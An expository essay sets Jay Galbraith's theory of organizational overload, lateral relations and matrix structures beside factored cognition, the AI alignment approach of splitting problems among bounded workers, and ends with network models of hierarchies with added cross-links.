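# Lateral relations, liaison roles and matrix structures: Galbraith's theory of organization design and its use for factored cognition

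## Hierarchies, exceptions and bounded workers

Organization design is the study of how firms and other large organizations divide work among people and combine the results. In the 1970s the organization theorist Jay Galbraith argued that no single structure is best, because tasks differ in how much people must still learn after starting them. A chain of command with good rules is enough when people know nearly everything in advance. Otherwise, questions the rules don't cover overload a few managers, and firms respond partly by letting people in different departments settle matters directly. Galbraith called these dealings lateral relations. The most elaborate form is the matrix structure, in which some people report to two managers.

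Factored cognition is a newer idea from artificial intelligence research. It means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces and giving each to a separate worker, a person or a language model, who never sees the whole problem. The workers are usually arranged in a tree, where questions go down and answers come back up. This looks a lot like a hierarchy without lateral relations, so it may have the same trouble that Galbraith described in firms.

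### Rules, exceptions and the way up

In a factory that makes pumps, designers draw the parts, buyers order the steel, machinists cut and bend it, and fitters assemble the pumps. This division of labor means that nobody has to know everything. It also creates interdependence, because the right choice in one subtask depends on what somebody does in another. For example, the thickness the designer picks for a bracket determines which press the machinist can use and what the buyer has to order.

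Managers deal with most of this in advance by issuing drawings, schedules and rules, such as "scrap any bracket more than half a millimetre out of true". In their research survey *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe a hierarchy as a set of nested decisions, in which choices made higher up narrow the choices left to the person on the spot. They add that a good division of labor makes tasks less interdependent, so each person has fewer things to watch.

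The brackets start to crack along the bend. They are all the right size, so the scrapping rule does not apply, and the machinist has no authority to change the drawing. This is an exception, a situation during the work that no rule or plan covers and that someone must therefore decide. The machinist tells the foreman, who tells the production manager. Neither has authority over the design office, so the case goes up to the general manager, the first person with authority over both the machinist and the designer. It then goes down through the head of design to the engineer who drew the bracket. She sees that the bend is too tight for the new batch of steel, and her answer goes back the same way. Passing an exception up to the first superior who oversees everyone affected is called upward referral. Here it takes five hand-overs in each direction.

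The employment contract helps explain why workers accept a manager's decision on an exception. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, explains the contract as a way of dealing with uncertainty. An employer who hires a secretary doesn't yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary doesn't much mind which. The contract lets the employer put off the choice until the facts are known. Authority over exceptions works the same way, since the firm can leave a case undecided until it arises, provided somebody then has the right to decide it.

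Managers have generally thought well of this system. Jonaityte and Warglien describe a "principle of exception" in accounting, under which managers step in when the figures show something out of line and can otherwise leave people alone. Running a factory this way takes little of a manager's time as long as exceptions are rare.

The machinist could also have walked across the yard to the design office and might have settled the matter with a designer in ten minutes. That would have been the simplest of the seven forms of lateral relation Galbraith distinguished, of which the matrix is the most complex. But the general manager, who may know that a second pump uses the same bracket, would not have heard about the change.

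### Limited attention

Galbraith started from the work of Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist whose lecture supplied the case of the secretary. Simon's central idea is bounded rationality, which means that people try to choose sensibly but can know and work out only a small part of what a perfect choice would require. The classical model of choice assumes that people know every alternative and all the consequences of each, and have one consistent measure for comparing them, but nobody running a factory has these.

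Simon came to the idea through a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. Their heads seemed to agree on the purpose of the programme, and neither seemed to be trying to gain power, yet they quarrelled continually over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on play supervision. In textbook economics, they would have balanced the return on one against the return on the other, but nobody could measure the returns. Each instead judged the budget by a more immediate goal. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children play with adult help.

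Dearborn and Simon later found a similar pattern in executives' readings of a single business case. People from sales and accounting mostly saw a sales problem, while people from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organization. Simon gives this as evidence that the narrowing has a cognitive basis. The result does show that people can read the same case and still see different problems, which matters for any scheme that relies on giving the right document to the right person.

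Simon lists several ways in which people manage decisions that would otherwise be impossible. They accept an option that is good enough, replace a vague goal with a concrete one they can measure, and divide the decision among specialists connected by lines of communication and authority. He concludes that large organizations can be understood only as machinery for coping with limited minds. He acknowledges that the evidence in 1978 consisted mostly of case studies of particular decisions. Nearly all the cases fitted his picture, but nobody knew how to use them for a formal test.

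Attention is the limit that matters most for hierarchies. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so most of the burden falls on the reader rather than the sender. He concluded that a new unit in an organization relieves the others only if it takes in more of what they used to receive than it puts out, or in his words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A foreman who forwards every complaint word for word does not reduce the load on the general manager. Lateral relations also use up attention, since the engineer who takes the machinist's question has to stop drawing to hear it.

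In the abstract of his 1974 paper *Organization Design*, Galbraith names Simon's theory of cognitive limits as the paper's guiding influence and says it aims to explain why task uncertainty goes together with organizational form. Task uncertainty is the gap between the information needed to perform a task at a given level and the information people already have when work begins. The wider the gap, the more exceptions arise during the work, and each needs someone's attention.

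### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organization, worked on factored cognition from about 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and during that time you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and willing as you are and has its own 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately. You could answer many more questions this way than you could alone. If every copy also has 100 assistants, you have 10,100 helpers after two levels, and it is an open question whether any problem would remain out of reach.

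The motive comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought wanted to train machines to deliberate, and the only concrete way it knew was to record people thinking in small, explicit steps, each within a narrow context. A machine can learn to imitate such steps, and by repeating them many times it might reason further than any one person could. This approach is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

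Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds the mechanism up in stages. H is a person with 15 minutes, x is the task, and f(x, n) is a procedure that may call on such people at most n times. The simplest procedure calls on one person, so f(x, n) = H(x). A better one is a relay, in which each person gets the task, the number of calls left and the previous person's notes. The third is recursion, in which whoever holds the task may put sub-questions to other people, who may do the same, up to the overall limit of n calls.

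Ought's example of recursion is the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The first worker sees a page with the question at the top, an empty body and an empty space for the reply. She asks what 300 * 5019 is. A second worker, who sees only that question on a fresh page, returns 1,505,700. The first worker then asks for 50 * 5019, and a third worker returns 250,950. One 5019 remains, so she asks a fourth worker to add 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019. The fourth worker returns 1,761,669, and the first worker submits it as her reply.

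The page is called a workspace, and it holds everything a worker sees and writes while handling its piece. The first worker is the parent of the other three because she assigned their pieces, and those three are siblings. The worker on 300 * 5019 doesn't know that the worker on 50 * 5019 exists. Each workspace has a budget of calls. A worker who asks a sub-question decides how many of those calls the sub-question may use, and the system deducts the number it actually used.

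With no limit on the number of calls, the procedure becomes Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is defined recursively as a person who can consult copies of that person, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build it, but it serves as an ideal that a real system might approximate.

With real people, the time spent waiting for answers creates a problem that doesn't arise in the ideal. If the first worker's clock runs while she waits, the whole tree has to finish inside her 15 minutes, but if it stops, she gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a new worker take over the page after each answer, working only from what is written there.

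Workers in factored cognition have two properties that employees lack. A worker is bounded if its total input and working time stay under a fixed limit. It is inspectable if someone can judge its output from a complete record of what it saw. Exact tests for both depend on details such as follow-up messages and pointers, which are references that a worker can pass on without opening. Simon's managers had limited minds, but they were not bounded in this sense. A machinist with ten years in the factory remembers many conversations that nobody recorded, and he learned from some of them which engineer to ask.

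When the worker is a language model, part of the limit is built in. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, notes that everything a model can reason over in one call must fit into its context window, which holds a fixed maximum amount of text. The task, the background knowledge, the earlier conversation and the intermediate results must all share that space. The window doesn't by itself limit how many calls a developer can chain together as one agent.

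Researchers still use trees of this kind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies AI debate, a method in which AI systems argue over a claim so that a judge with limited resources can reach the right verdict. It focuses on problems that break down recursively and relies on an "aggregator" that looks at one problem at a time, together with the sub-problems directly beneath it. In the simplest version, the aggregator accepts a claim if all the supporting claims are correct. If each problem splits into q others and the tree is d levels deep, checking every end point takes q^d queries, which is a million for ten sub-problems and six levels. A usable protocol therefore has to leave most of the tree unvisited.

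### Where the two meet

Multiplication is an easy case because its pieces barely depend on each other. The partial products meet only in the final sum, which the parent handles. Another of Ought's questions, how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub, is harder to split. One worker reports that a dime has a volume of 0.34 cubic centimetres. Suppose a sibling reports the volume of the tub. Neither has made a mistake, but dividing the tub's volume by the dime's gives the wrong answer for loose dimes, which leave gaps when poured in. The worker with the dime may have wondered about the gaps, but under plain recursion a worker can only ask questions downward or send a reply, so it can only mention the doubt in its reply and leave the parent to act on it. The machinist had a stronger form of upward referral, because the foreman could come back with an answer while the job was still open.

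A parent one level up will probably notice. But in a deep tree, the two workers may have no common ancestor for many levels, and that ancestor may receive only a number from each side. Ought worries that a large computation could fail for non-local reasons. Every worker could do its best with what it sees, and no single step would look wrong, so the failure could go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole computation.

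*Artificial Organisations* (2026) explicitly draws the parallel with firms, arguing that language-model agents with limited context windows face constraints "directly analogous to human bounded rationality". It infers that designers should look for reliability in the structure that connects the agents rather than in the training of each one. It also borrows Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, hierarchies in which most interaction happens within the parts rather than between them. A tree of isolated workers suits problems with this structure, but it works poorly when the parts of a problem need to exchange more information than the tree can carry.

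The analogy is plausible but inexact. Copies of one model have no careers or departments to protect, and an extra layer of them costs far less than an extra layer of managers, so some of what lateral relations do in a firm may have no counterpart in a tree. But on Simon's account, the two administrators in Milwaukee disagreed because each held a different piece of the problem, apparently not because they were fighting over territory. Identical workers with different pieces could disagree for the same reason.

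Do lateral relations relieve an overloaded hierarchy when tasks are uncertain, as Galbraith says they do? And which of them could a tree of bounded workers use? The second question is difficult because any message from another branch adds to what a worker has to read and what an inspector later has to check.

The evidence on firms consists of mathematical models of hierarchies with and without cross-links, surveys that compare many organizations, and records and case reports of companies that adopted a matrix. The evidence on trees of workers consists of experiments in which people or models handled separate pieces of a task, sometimes with added communication, and reports by developers who run systems of several agents. Some of these sources are stronger evidence than others. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, a survey shows which things occur together, and a developer's report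 usually describes only the design the developer kept.

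## Galbraith's theory of overload and lateral relations

In his 1974 article *Organization Design*, Galbraith starts with a large firm that has separate departments for design, fabrication, assembly and testing. Each department depends on the others, and only the general manager oversees them all. He then works out what happens as the firm's task gets harder to predict.

### From uncertainty to overload

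People can plan most of a task in advance if they understand it well. Otherwise they learn as they go, and what they learn forces changes to the schedule, the priorities and the allocation of people and machines. Somebody has to decide on each change and tell everyone it affects. Galbraith's basic proposition is therefore that the more uncertain the task, the more information decision makers have to exchange during the work to reach a given standard.

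Overload depends on the performance standard as well as the task. If a firm has promised a pump within a year, a casting that arrives two weeks late need not cause a problem. If it has promised the same pump within a month, the late casting is an exception and someone has to decide what to do. Galbraith therefore counts tougher competition as a source of overload, along with new technology and a wider range of products.

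The firm has three ordinary ways of coping. The first two, which the pump factory uses, are following rules and referring exceptions up the hierarchy. These are enough while exceptions are few. Rules take the least effort, because nobody needs to communicate when one applies.

As exceptions become more common, managers set targets. They give the wing designers a weight, a budget and a delivery date, and no longer tell them how to work. The designers can then change the design many times without asking anyone, because the people building the fuselage rely only on the weight and the date. The designers refer a problem to their managers only when they are about to miss a target.

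Targets eventually fail too, because managers set them from forecasts, which are often wrong when the task is uncertain. People then miss more targets and refer more cases upward. When cases arrive faster than superiors can settle them, the hierarchy is overloaded. Galbraith gives no formula for when this happens and no unit for measuring the information, so the theory is easier to illustrate than to test.

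### Four responses and their costs

Galbraith names four responses to overload. Slack resources and self-contained tasks reduce the amount of information people have to exchange, while vertical information systems and lateral relations increase the amount they can handle. Boeing, the aircraft maker Galbraith studied in the 1960s, provides an example of each.

Slack is any resource, such as time, stock or money, that a firm has beyond what a job would need if everything went to plan. A workshop that could make a part in three weeks may quote six, so that a machine can break down without anyone having to rearrange the other orders. *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems* (Galbraith, 1968) describes how Boeing developed its 707 and 727 airliners this way. Planners set rough due dates with time to spare, and people made daily decisions knowing only what was happening in their own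 department. This slack makes customers wait longer. At a rural medical clinic in the same paper, the slack was the patients' time. They arrived unscheduled, saw one doctor who sent them on to others, and queued for each one, so the doctors were always busy.

After 1964, airlines wanted jets quickly, and Boeing lost sales if it fell behind. Boeing cut the slack in its schedules, but work on the new 737 and 747 was still uncertain, so it needed another way to handle the uncertainty.

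One option was to create self-contained tasks by giving each group all the people and equipment it needs for its own output. Boeing could have reorganized around the tail, the wing and the body, replacing one large scheduling problem with several small ones. A head of wings could then have settled most exceptions about wings without going further up. The drawback is a loss of specialization, because a group that makes only wings may not have enough work for a full-time expert in metal fatigue. Galbraith cites a study by Marquis and Straight in which functional organizations, where people work in departments according to their skill, did technically better work than project organizations, where each project has its own staff. In *The Structuring of Organizations*, a synthesis of research on structure, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg retells a similar case from Galbraith's 1973 book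 *Designing Complex Organizations*. A data-processing department organized by project delivered its work on time but with technical faults, and many of its programmers left.

Boeing kept its functional departments and invested in a vertical information system for the 747. The system collected far more detail in one place, using a scheduling model similar to PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique). PERT maps each step of a project and the steps that must come before it, so planners can see how a delay in one department will affect the others.

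Galbraith illustrates the limits of local information with a workshop dispatcher who has to choose the next job for a free machine. He starts a long one, but an hour later he has to interrupt it for an urgent order that was already in another department when he chose. If he had known about the order, he could have fitted in a 45-minute job and avoided setting up the machine twice.

A central schedule goes out of date as machines break down and people fall ill, so planners have to revise it often, which takes clerks and computers. One clinic had a central staff of twenty who booked appointments from a full list of the doctors' free hours. But patients missed appointments and doctors had to leave for other duties. On average, each doctor lost fifteen minutes a day and patients waited half an hour per appointment. The clinic then switched to a computer system that updated the schedule continuously,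 at an extra cost of about $75,000 a year.

More data also takes up more of managers' attention, as Simon had warned. Mintzberg quotes him comparing a US State Department plan to offering more water as a cure for drowning. The department planned to spend $3.5 million on equipment that could take in cables at 1,200 lines a minute, while the old teletypes handled 100 words a minute.

The fourth response, lateral relations, keeps the existing departments but lets their members make some decisions jointly, which moves those decisions down to the level where the information already is. Boeing, for example, had production planning committees for sections of the aircraft. The wing committee had members from engineering, industrial engineering, production control, manufacturing and quality control.

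Joint decisions take time away from other work. Galbraith, Downey and Kates (2002), in *How Networks Undergird the Lateral Capability of an Organization*, list more meetings and more conflict among the drawbacks. They also warn that one department may bully the others into accepting its view. They think it is even worse when people compromise to protect their relationships and leave the issue unresolved.

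A firm can combine these responses, and Galbraith expects managers to choose whatever costs least in their circumstances. All four have rough counterparts in a tree of workers. Its designers can allow more calls per question, split the problem into pieces that depend little on each other, give parents better summaries of the answers they receive, or let siblings exchange messages.

### Whether the list is complete

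Galbraith claims that the four responses are exhaustive, so managers must adopt at least one of them when uncertainty rises. If they choose none, they get slack by default, as work runs late and over budget until performance falls to a level the firm's hierarchy can handle. In his view, the amount of information a task requires always ends up equal to the amount the organization can process, and managers can only choose how the two are matched.

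Galbraith mentions a probable fifth response, acting on the environment. A pump maker that signs a ten-year contract with a steelworks will have fewer surprises about steel and can keep its internal structure as it is. He notes that such moves also have costs, which managers should compare with those of the other four responses. His 1977 book, also called *Organization Design*, has a chapter on the organization and its environment and another that works through an example of smoothing production.

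If a task requires more information than people can process, then logically they must either reduce the requirement or increase their capacity. But it doesn't follow that there are exactly two ways of doing each, as Galbraith claims. A third clinic in the 1968 paper sent new patients a long questionnaire before they came, so that it could guess their diagnosis and book the right doctors. This reduces uncertainty before work begins, but it doesn't clearly belong to any of the four categories. Training is also hard to place. Mintzberg lists the standardization of workers' skills as a separate means of coordination, since people who have learned the same procedures know what to expect from each other. A defender of Galbraith could call the questionnaire an information system and say that training narrows the information gap from the start. But if the categories are that broad, the claim excludes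 very little.

The claim about slack by default can't fail if every overrun counts as slack, even one caused by a strike or a bad design. A test would need to measure the information load and the capacity to handle it independently of performance. Researchers could then look for firms whose tasks had become more uncertain but whose structure, information systems and lateral contacts hadn't changed. Galbraith's theory predicts longer delivery times, larger stocks or overruns in these firms, so he would be wrong if they still performed to their old standard.

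Such firms would be hard to find, because people telephone each other whether or not a manager has planned for it. In the 1973 book, Galbraith acknowledges that even task forces may form informally. So a firm that makes no choice may end up with lateral relations instead of slack, or with some of each. A tree of bounded workers would allow a cleaner test, since a worker can't reach a sibling unless a designer has built the connection.

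The 1968 paper contains an early statistical test that bears on part of the claim. Galbraith and Donald Marquis studied 32 research and development projects for NASA and the US Department of Defense and tried to predict which would overrun their cost and schedule. They recorded whether each project used PERT, relied heavily on subcontractors, had a functional organization and had been won by competitive bidding. They used bidding as their measure of slack, on the assumption that a firm with no competitors can pad its estimates.

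Galbraith reports that overruns were most likely in functional organizations that had many subcontractors and did not use PERT. This fits the theory, because these projects had a lot to coordinate and lacked both project groups and a central schedule. Contracts won by competitive bidding also overran more often.

This is weak evidence. The model had eight predictors for only 32 projects. Researchers normally want a t-value, an estimated effect divided by its standard error, of at least about 2 in either direction. It was 2.04 for the combination of functional organization, subcontracting and no PERT, but only 1.02 for competitive bidding, although Galbraith counted both as significant. The strongest result, at −2.50, was that project organizations with many subcontractors and no PERT did best of all, which he couldn't explain. Even a clear effect of competitive bidding would be little evidence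 about overload, because an overrun is measured against the estimate, so a padded estimate makes an overrun less likely whatever happens inside the firm.

### The seven lateral devices

Galbraith orders the lateral devices from simplest to most elaborate. A firm adds a more elaborate device only when the simpler ones aren't enough, and it keeps the simpler ones in place.

The first lateral relation is **direct contact**, in which two managers who share a problem settle it by talking to each other. If the testers find a fault, for example, their manager can ask the manager of assembly for a change without involving anyone above them. Neither manager gains formal power, and the arrangement ends once the problem is resolved.

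Direct contact depends on knowing whom to call. Galbraith and colleagues later described personal networks as the foundation of all lateral work, and they recommend building them by rotating people between jobs and seating them near each other. While BMW was developing a new model, it moved product designers, process designers, purchasing negotiators, training designers, marketing managers and financial analysts into the factory that built the prototype. Direct contact becomes wasteful when two departments have so much to settle that their managers are always on the telephone.

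The firm can then create a **liaison role**, a specialized job handling communication between the two departments. Galbraith's example is an engineer who belongs to the engineering department but has his desk in the plant. He answers questions on the spot and passes on requests for changes, but the departments still make the decisions. The role lasts as long as there is enough communication between the departments to justify it.

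A liaison role has no formal authority, but the person in it can become influential. Mintzberg describes purchasing engineers who spend most of their time in the engineering department, helping to choose components and write specifications. This lets them put the purchasing department's view while the design is still easy to change. He also describes Rees, an accountant in a manufacturing plant, whose job gave him direct links to head office. At a meeting, a senior manager proposed dropping a bonus scheme for maintenance workers. Rees, who had no authority over the matter, announced that head office had introduced the scheme and that the plant was going to make it work. The meeting broke up in embarrassment, and the plant's executives came to see Rees as head office's unofficial spokesman.

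Both of these devices connect two departments at a time. When a problem involves seven or eight departments, talks between pairs of them can't settle it, so it goes back up the hierarchy. A **task force** brings together representatives from every affected department, some full-time and others part-time. They decide as a group, since each member knows how a proposal would affect their own department. Once they solve the problem, the group dissolves and its members return to their normal work.

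In one company described in the 1973 book, a foreman with a problem on the assembly floor calls in a process engineer and people from the laboratory and quality control. If the faulty part came from a supplier, he also calls purchasing. An aerospace firm in the same book has a more formal process: when a weekly design review reveals a serious problem, the firm appoints a task force with a deadline and limits on what it may decide. A task force may therefore have some authority, but only over its own problem.

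If similar problems keep coming up, managers make the group permanent, and it becomes a **team**. The members still try to agree, but they need a leader who can decide when they don't. Galbraith considers the choice of leader critical because it determines whose goals take priority in a deadlock. Leadership of a new-product team may pass from the technical manager to the production manager and then to the marketing manager as the product gets closer to the market. Each already has authority over a department, so the firm doesn't have to create a new position. But often no department is the obvious choice to lead.

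Managers can then create an **integrating role** for someone outside the departments, with a title such as product manager or project manager. This person brings the department heads together and manages how they reach a decision, but doesn't make it for them. The position lasts as long as the product or project. The integrator has no formal power over the departments, and gets influence from reporting to the general manager, from expertise and from being neutral between the departments. In the 1973 book, Galbraith says that an integrator must be able to listen to a proposal in "marketing talk" and explain it in "engineering talk".

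Mintzberg takes an example from the management researcher Leonard Sayles. Ellen Fisher is in charge of a new soap, and the sales department has promised to win a large chain store as a customer if the soap is ready by 1 September. The head of market research wants to test the soap in two cities first, which would delay it. Manufacturing doesn't want to commit to such a large order by that date. Fisher has no authority over either of them, so she has to find out which of their objections are serious and which requirements they could relax, and then negotiate.

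The more uncertain the task, the harder it is to win such arguments through expertise alone. The integrator then needs formal power, which makes the job a **managerial linking role**. Galbraith adds this power through the budget, in three steps. In the first, the departments still draw up their budgets, but the linking manager has to approve them. In the second, the linking manager drafts the budget and the departments respond. In the third, the linking manager receives the money and buys work from the departments. Fisher could now tell manufacturing what she would pay for and when she needed it. These powers are a permanent part of the job, but the people who do the work still report only to their department heads.

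A **matrix structure** gives some people two bosses. In the 1968 study of research projects, Galbraith classed a project as functional if its professional staff sat in their functional department, received their work from a functional manager and had their performance reviewed there. It was a project organization if all three ties were to the project manager. A linking manager who controls the whole budget may still have none of these ties to the engineers she pays for. In a matrix, she and the head of engineering would share authority over them, for example by rating their work together.

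Some people in a matrix have only one boss. In Mintzberg's example of an international firm, the manager of one product in one region reports to both the head of the region and the worldwide head of the product, but her subordinates report only to her. A matrix like this may last for years, whereas in research laboratories and aerospace firms people move between projects and get a new second boss each time.

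The matrix is the last device on the list, and managers use it when they can't put either of two groupings first, such as product divisions and functional departments. Mintzberg takes an example from *Matrix organization designs* (Galbraith, 1971) about a high-technology company whose products were constantly changing. Some managers wanted product divisions to deal with the complicated schedules. The engineering manager objected that this would weaken his department when morale was already low and people were leaving. A matrix gives both sides equal power, so the two bosses have to negotiate. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up to the first manager above them both, as in any hierarchy.

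Mintzberg reduces the seven devices to four. He leaves out direct contact because it is informal, groups teams, task forces and standing committees together, and combines the two kinds of integrator. He expects firms to use such devices where work is specialized, complex and highly interdependent. Without specialization or interdependence, people have little to coordinate, and if the work is simple, supervision or standard procedures are enough. He also expects the stronger devices to require many more managers, and estimates that a matrix roughly doubles their number.

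### When the question itself is unclear

Galbraith assumes that people know what they need to find out. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, the organization theorists Daft and Lengel (1986) object that a major problem for managers is a lack of clarity rather than a lack of data. They use "uncertainty" for missing answers to questions that people can already state. They use "equivocality", a term from the psychologist Karl Weick, for situations with several conflicting interpretations, where people aren't sure which questions to ask.

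Daft and Lengel illustrate uncertainty with the game of twenty questions, in which each yes or no brings the player closer to identifying an object. An experimenter could create equivocality in a laboratory by giving the players contradictory instructions or leaving them to invent the game. Daft and Lengel also describe a situation mathematically, as a space of variables. In these terms, uncertainty means not knowing a variable's value, while equivocality means not knowing whether the variable exists.

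In a firm, the two call for different kinds of work. If more clerks are leaving than usual, managers can survey them about their reasons. If managers are deciding whether to buy another company, no data can show for certain whether the companies would fit together. The managers have to talk until they agree on what problem they are trying to solve and whether the purchase would solve it.

Ought's question about how many dimes fill a bathtub involves both a missing fact and an ambiguous word. A worker can look up the volume of the tub, but no measurement will settle whether "fill" means putting the dimes in loose or in neat stacks.

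Daft and Lengel argue that people need rich information to deal with equivocality. Information is rich, in their sense, if it can change someone's understanding within a given time. They rank face-to-face conversation as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and tables of numbers. Richer media allow quick replies and carry more cues, such as tone of voice.

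They then rank seven ways of coordinating work, from those best suited to unclear questions to those best suited to supplying data. The order is group meetings, integrators, direct contact, planning, special reports, formal information systems and rules. The table shows where Galbraith's lateral devices fall in this ranking and in Mintzberg's shorter list.

| Device in *Organization Design* | Mintzberg | Daft and Lengel (1 = best for unclear questions) |
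|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Left out as informal | Direct contact (3) |
| Liaison role | Liaison position | Part-time integrator (2) |
| Task force | Task force | Group meeting (1) |
| Team | Standing committee | Group meeting (1) |
| Integrating role | Integrating manager | Full-time integrator (2) |
| Managerial linking role | Integrating manager | No separate entry |
| Matrix structure | Matrix structure | No separate entry, but uses frequent group meetings (1) |

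Daft and Lengel rank all the lateral devices they consider in the top three places, so they agree with Galbraith that these devices are useful, but they disagree about why and when. Galbraith says a firm adds a task force when there are too many departments for discussions in pairs. Daft and Lengel would also recommend face-to-face discussion for a problem that comes up only occasionally, if the people involved see it differently. They add that one device often can't replace another. A computer system and a task force may both carry a lot of information, but the system won't settle a dispute over what the figures mean, and a meeting is a poor way to distribute figures.

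Daft and Lengel distinguish how much departments depend on each other from how differently their members think. Industrial and mechanical engineers may depend on each other constantly, but they have similar training, so they can coordinate mostly through schedules and shared databases. A scientist and a lawyer may struggle to understand each other even if they rarely have to work together. They recommend full-time integrators, task forces, teams and possibly a matrix only where departments both depend heavily on each other and think very differently.

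This would make the more elaborate devices unnecessary in many firms where Galbraith's theory might call for them. But Daft and Lengel call their ranking tentative and acknowledge that nobody had tested it. They rely on earlier studies, several by Daft or Lengel, which found that people prefer to talk face to face about ambiguous matters, but this preference doesn't show that talking led to better decisions. Galbraith also took some account of meaning, since his integrator spends much of the day translating between departments. But his theory gives no way to tell in advance whether resolving an exception requires a fact or an agreement.

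In factored cognition, workers communicate only in writing, which Daft and Lengel place in the lower part of their ranking of media. The ranking may not apply to language models, which have no tone of voice for writing to leave out and can answer a written question within seconds. But quick replies help only if a worker can ask what a message meant and then ask again, and plain recursion gives a worker no way to ask its parent what "fill" means.

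## Models of when cross-links relieve a hierarchy

An invented firm can illustrate how much lateral relations relieve an overloaded superior. A director has ten managers, and each manager has ten employees. Each employee raises 0.1 exceptions per round of work on average, so the firm has about ten per round. Each exception also involves one other employee, chosen at random from the remaining 99. If that employee is one of the 9 in the same department, their manager can settle the exception. If that employee is one of the 90 in other departments, the exception goes up to the director. She therefore receives 90/99 of the exceptions, or about 9.1 per round. If she can settle five per round, her backlog grows by about four each round.

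Now the firm creates a liaison role between two departments, which lets them settle everything that concerns only those two without the director. Ten departments make 45 pairs. If exceptions are spread evenly across the pairs, one liaison removes 1/45 of the director's load, or 0.2 cases per round, and the firm would need 21 liaisons to bring her load below five cases. If half of all cross-department exceptions instead arise between design and fabrication, because both are working on a new pump, a single liaison between them removes half her load and leaves about 4.5 cases, which she can handle.

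A liaison is therefore useful where interdependence is concentrated. However, he now has about 4.5 cases per round to handle, nearly as many as the director could settle, so the arrangement works only if he has time for them. Concentration also makes it more attractive to put both departments under one manager, another of Galbraith's responses, which would relieve the director of the same cases.

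### Links added to a hierarchy

Real hierarchies have more levels and more places to put a link. In *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003) compared many such arrangements on a computer. They were responding to economists who had found hierarchies almost as efficient as possible because they connect N people with only N − 1 links. Those economists usually assumed that people can split a task into independent parts, as in adding a long list of numbers. Ought's multiplication example is such a task. Dodds and colleagues argue that in most firms, goals are vague and change during the work, so people constantly need to ask each other questions.

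Their model starts with a pure hierarchy and adds links one at a time, drawing each at random. The chance that the next link joins two particular people depends on two quantities. D is the depth of their lowest common superior, which is 0 if that superior is the head of the organization. The distance x depends on how many levels each person is below that superior, written d₁ and d₂:

x = √(d₁² + d₂² − 2)

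Two people with the same immediate superior have a distance of 0. The probability of a link is then proportional to

e^(−D/λ) × e^(−x/ζ)

The parameter λ controls how quickly links become rarer further down the hierarchy, and ζ controls how quickly they become rarer with distance. A very large λ makes D irrelevant, while a λ near zero restricts links to pairs with the smallest D. The parameter ζ works the same way for x.

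Suppose both parameters are 0.5 in the firm with ten departments. Two managers have D = 0 and x = 0, so they are the pair most likely to be linked. Two employees in the same department have D = 1 and x = 0, so a link between them is about 1/7 as likely as one between two managers. Two employees in different departments have D = 0 and x = √6, so a link between them is about 1/134 as likely as one between two managers.

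Different values of λ and ζ produce five families of networks. The last column of the table gives estimates of how many people each kind of organization could have before its busiest member exceeded a fixed limit on messages, when anyone may need to contact anyone else.

| Family | λ | ζ | Where the added links go | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Very large | Very large | Anywhere | 1,600 |
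| Local team | Very large | Near 0 | Between people with the same immediate superior | 1,800 |
| Random interdivisional | Near 0 | Very large | Between people in different top-level divisions | 2,400 |
| Core-periphery | Near 0 | Near 0 | Among the people just below the head | 5,500 |
| Multiscale | Medium | Medium | At every level, but most densely near the top | 9,300 |

To test a network, the program has people send messages to each other. Another parameter sets how far away the recipients tend to be, from only teammates to anyone in the organization. Each person who handles a message passes it to whichever contact is closest to the recipient in the hierarchy. Superiors know which of their units the recipient belongs to, but not where in that unit. If nobody has a useful sideways link, the message goes up.

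Dodds and colleagues measured two kinds of robustness. Congestion robustness means that no individual gets too many messages. They measured it by the share of all messages that pass through the busiest person. In the invented firm, that person is the director, and the share is 90/99. Connectivity robustness means that the organization stays connected when people drop out. To measure this, they removed people in various orders, such as from the top down or starting with the best connected, and recorded what fraction of the rest still belonged to the largest connected group.

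The main congestion test used a six-level hierarchy of about 3,900 people, with five subordinates per superior. Together, people sent ten messages per time step. Multiscale networks got most of their relief from the first 3,900 or so added links. Random, local team and random interdivisional networks needed roughly ten times as many links for similar relief. Core-periphery networks sometimes did slightly better than multiscale ones, but small changes in the parameters could make them much worse, and adding links sometimes increased the load on the busiest person.

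The 3,900 links are few compared with the 7.6 million possible pairs, but they double the organization's total links and give each person two new contacts on average. A firm could probably accept these extra contacts more easily than a bounded worker could.

The invented firm shows why links near the top are so effective when interdependence is widespread. Connecting all ten managers takes 45 links and lets every cross-department message bypass the director. Connecting employees directly would take 4,500 links to do the same. The managers would have no more messages to pass on than before, because these messages already went through them on the way to and from the director.

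Local team links correspond to letting siblings in a tree exchange messages, which seems the most obvious addition to factored cognition. These links did little for messages between distant branches, because most teams are at the bottom and a link between teammates there brings the message no closer to its recipient. When people needed to contact only their own teammates, all five families did equally well. With no messages to send and nobody dropping out, the pure hierarchy was best because it has the fewest links. This agrees with Galbraith's claim that lateral relations are worth adding only when a task is uncertain enough.

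Local team networks also broke up most easily when people were removed from the top down. Random and random interdivisional networks held together best, but multiscale networks did nearly as well and began to disintegrate only after the top four of the six levels had been removed. Only multiscale networks did well on both tests.

### Short paths and long queues

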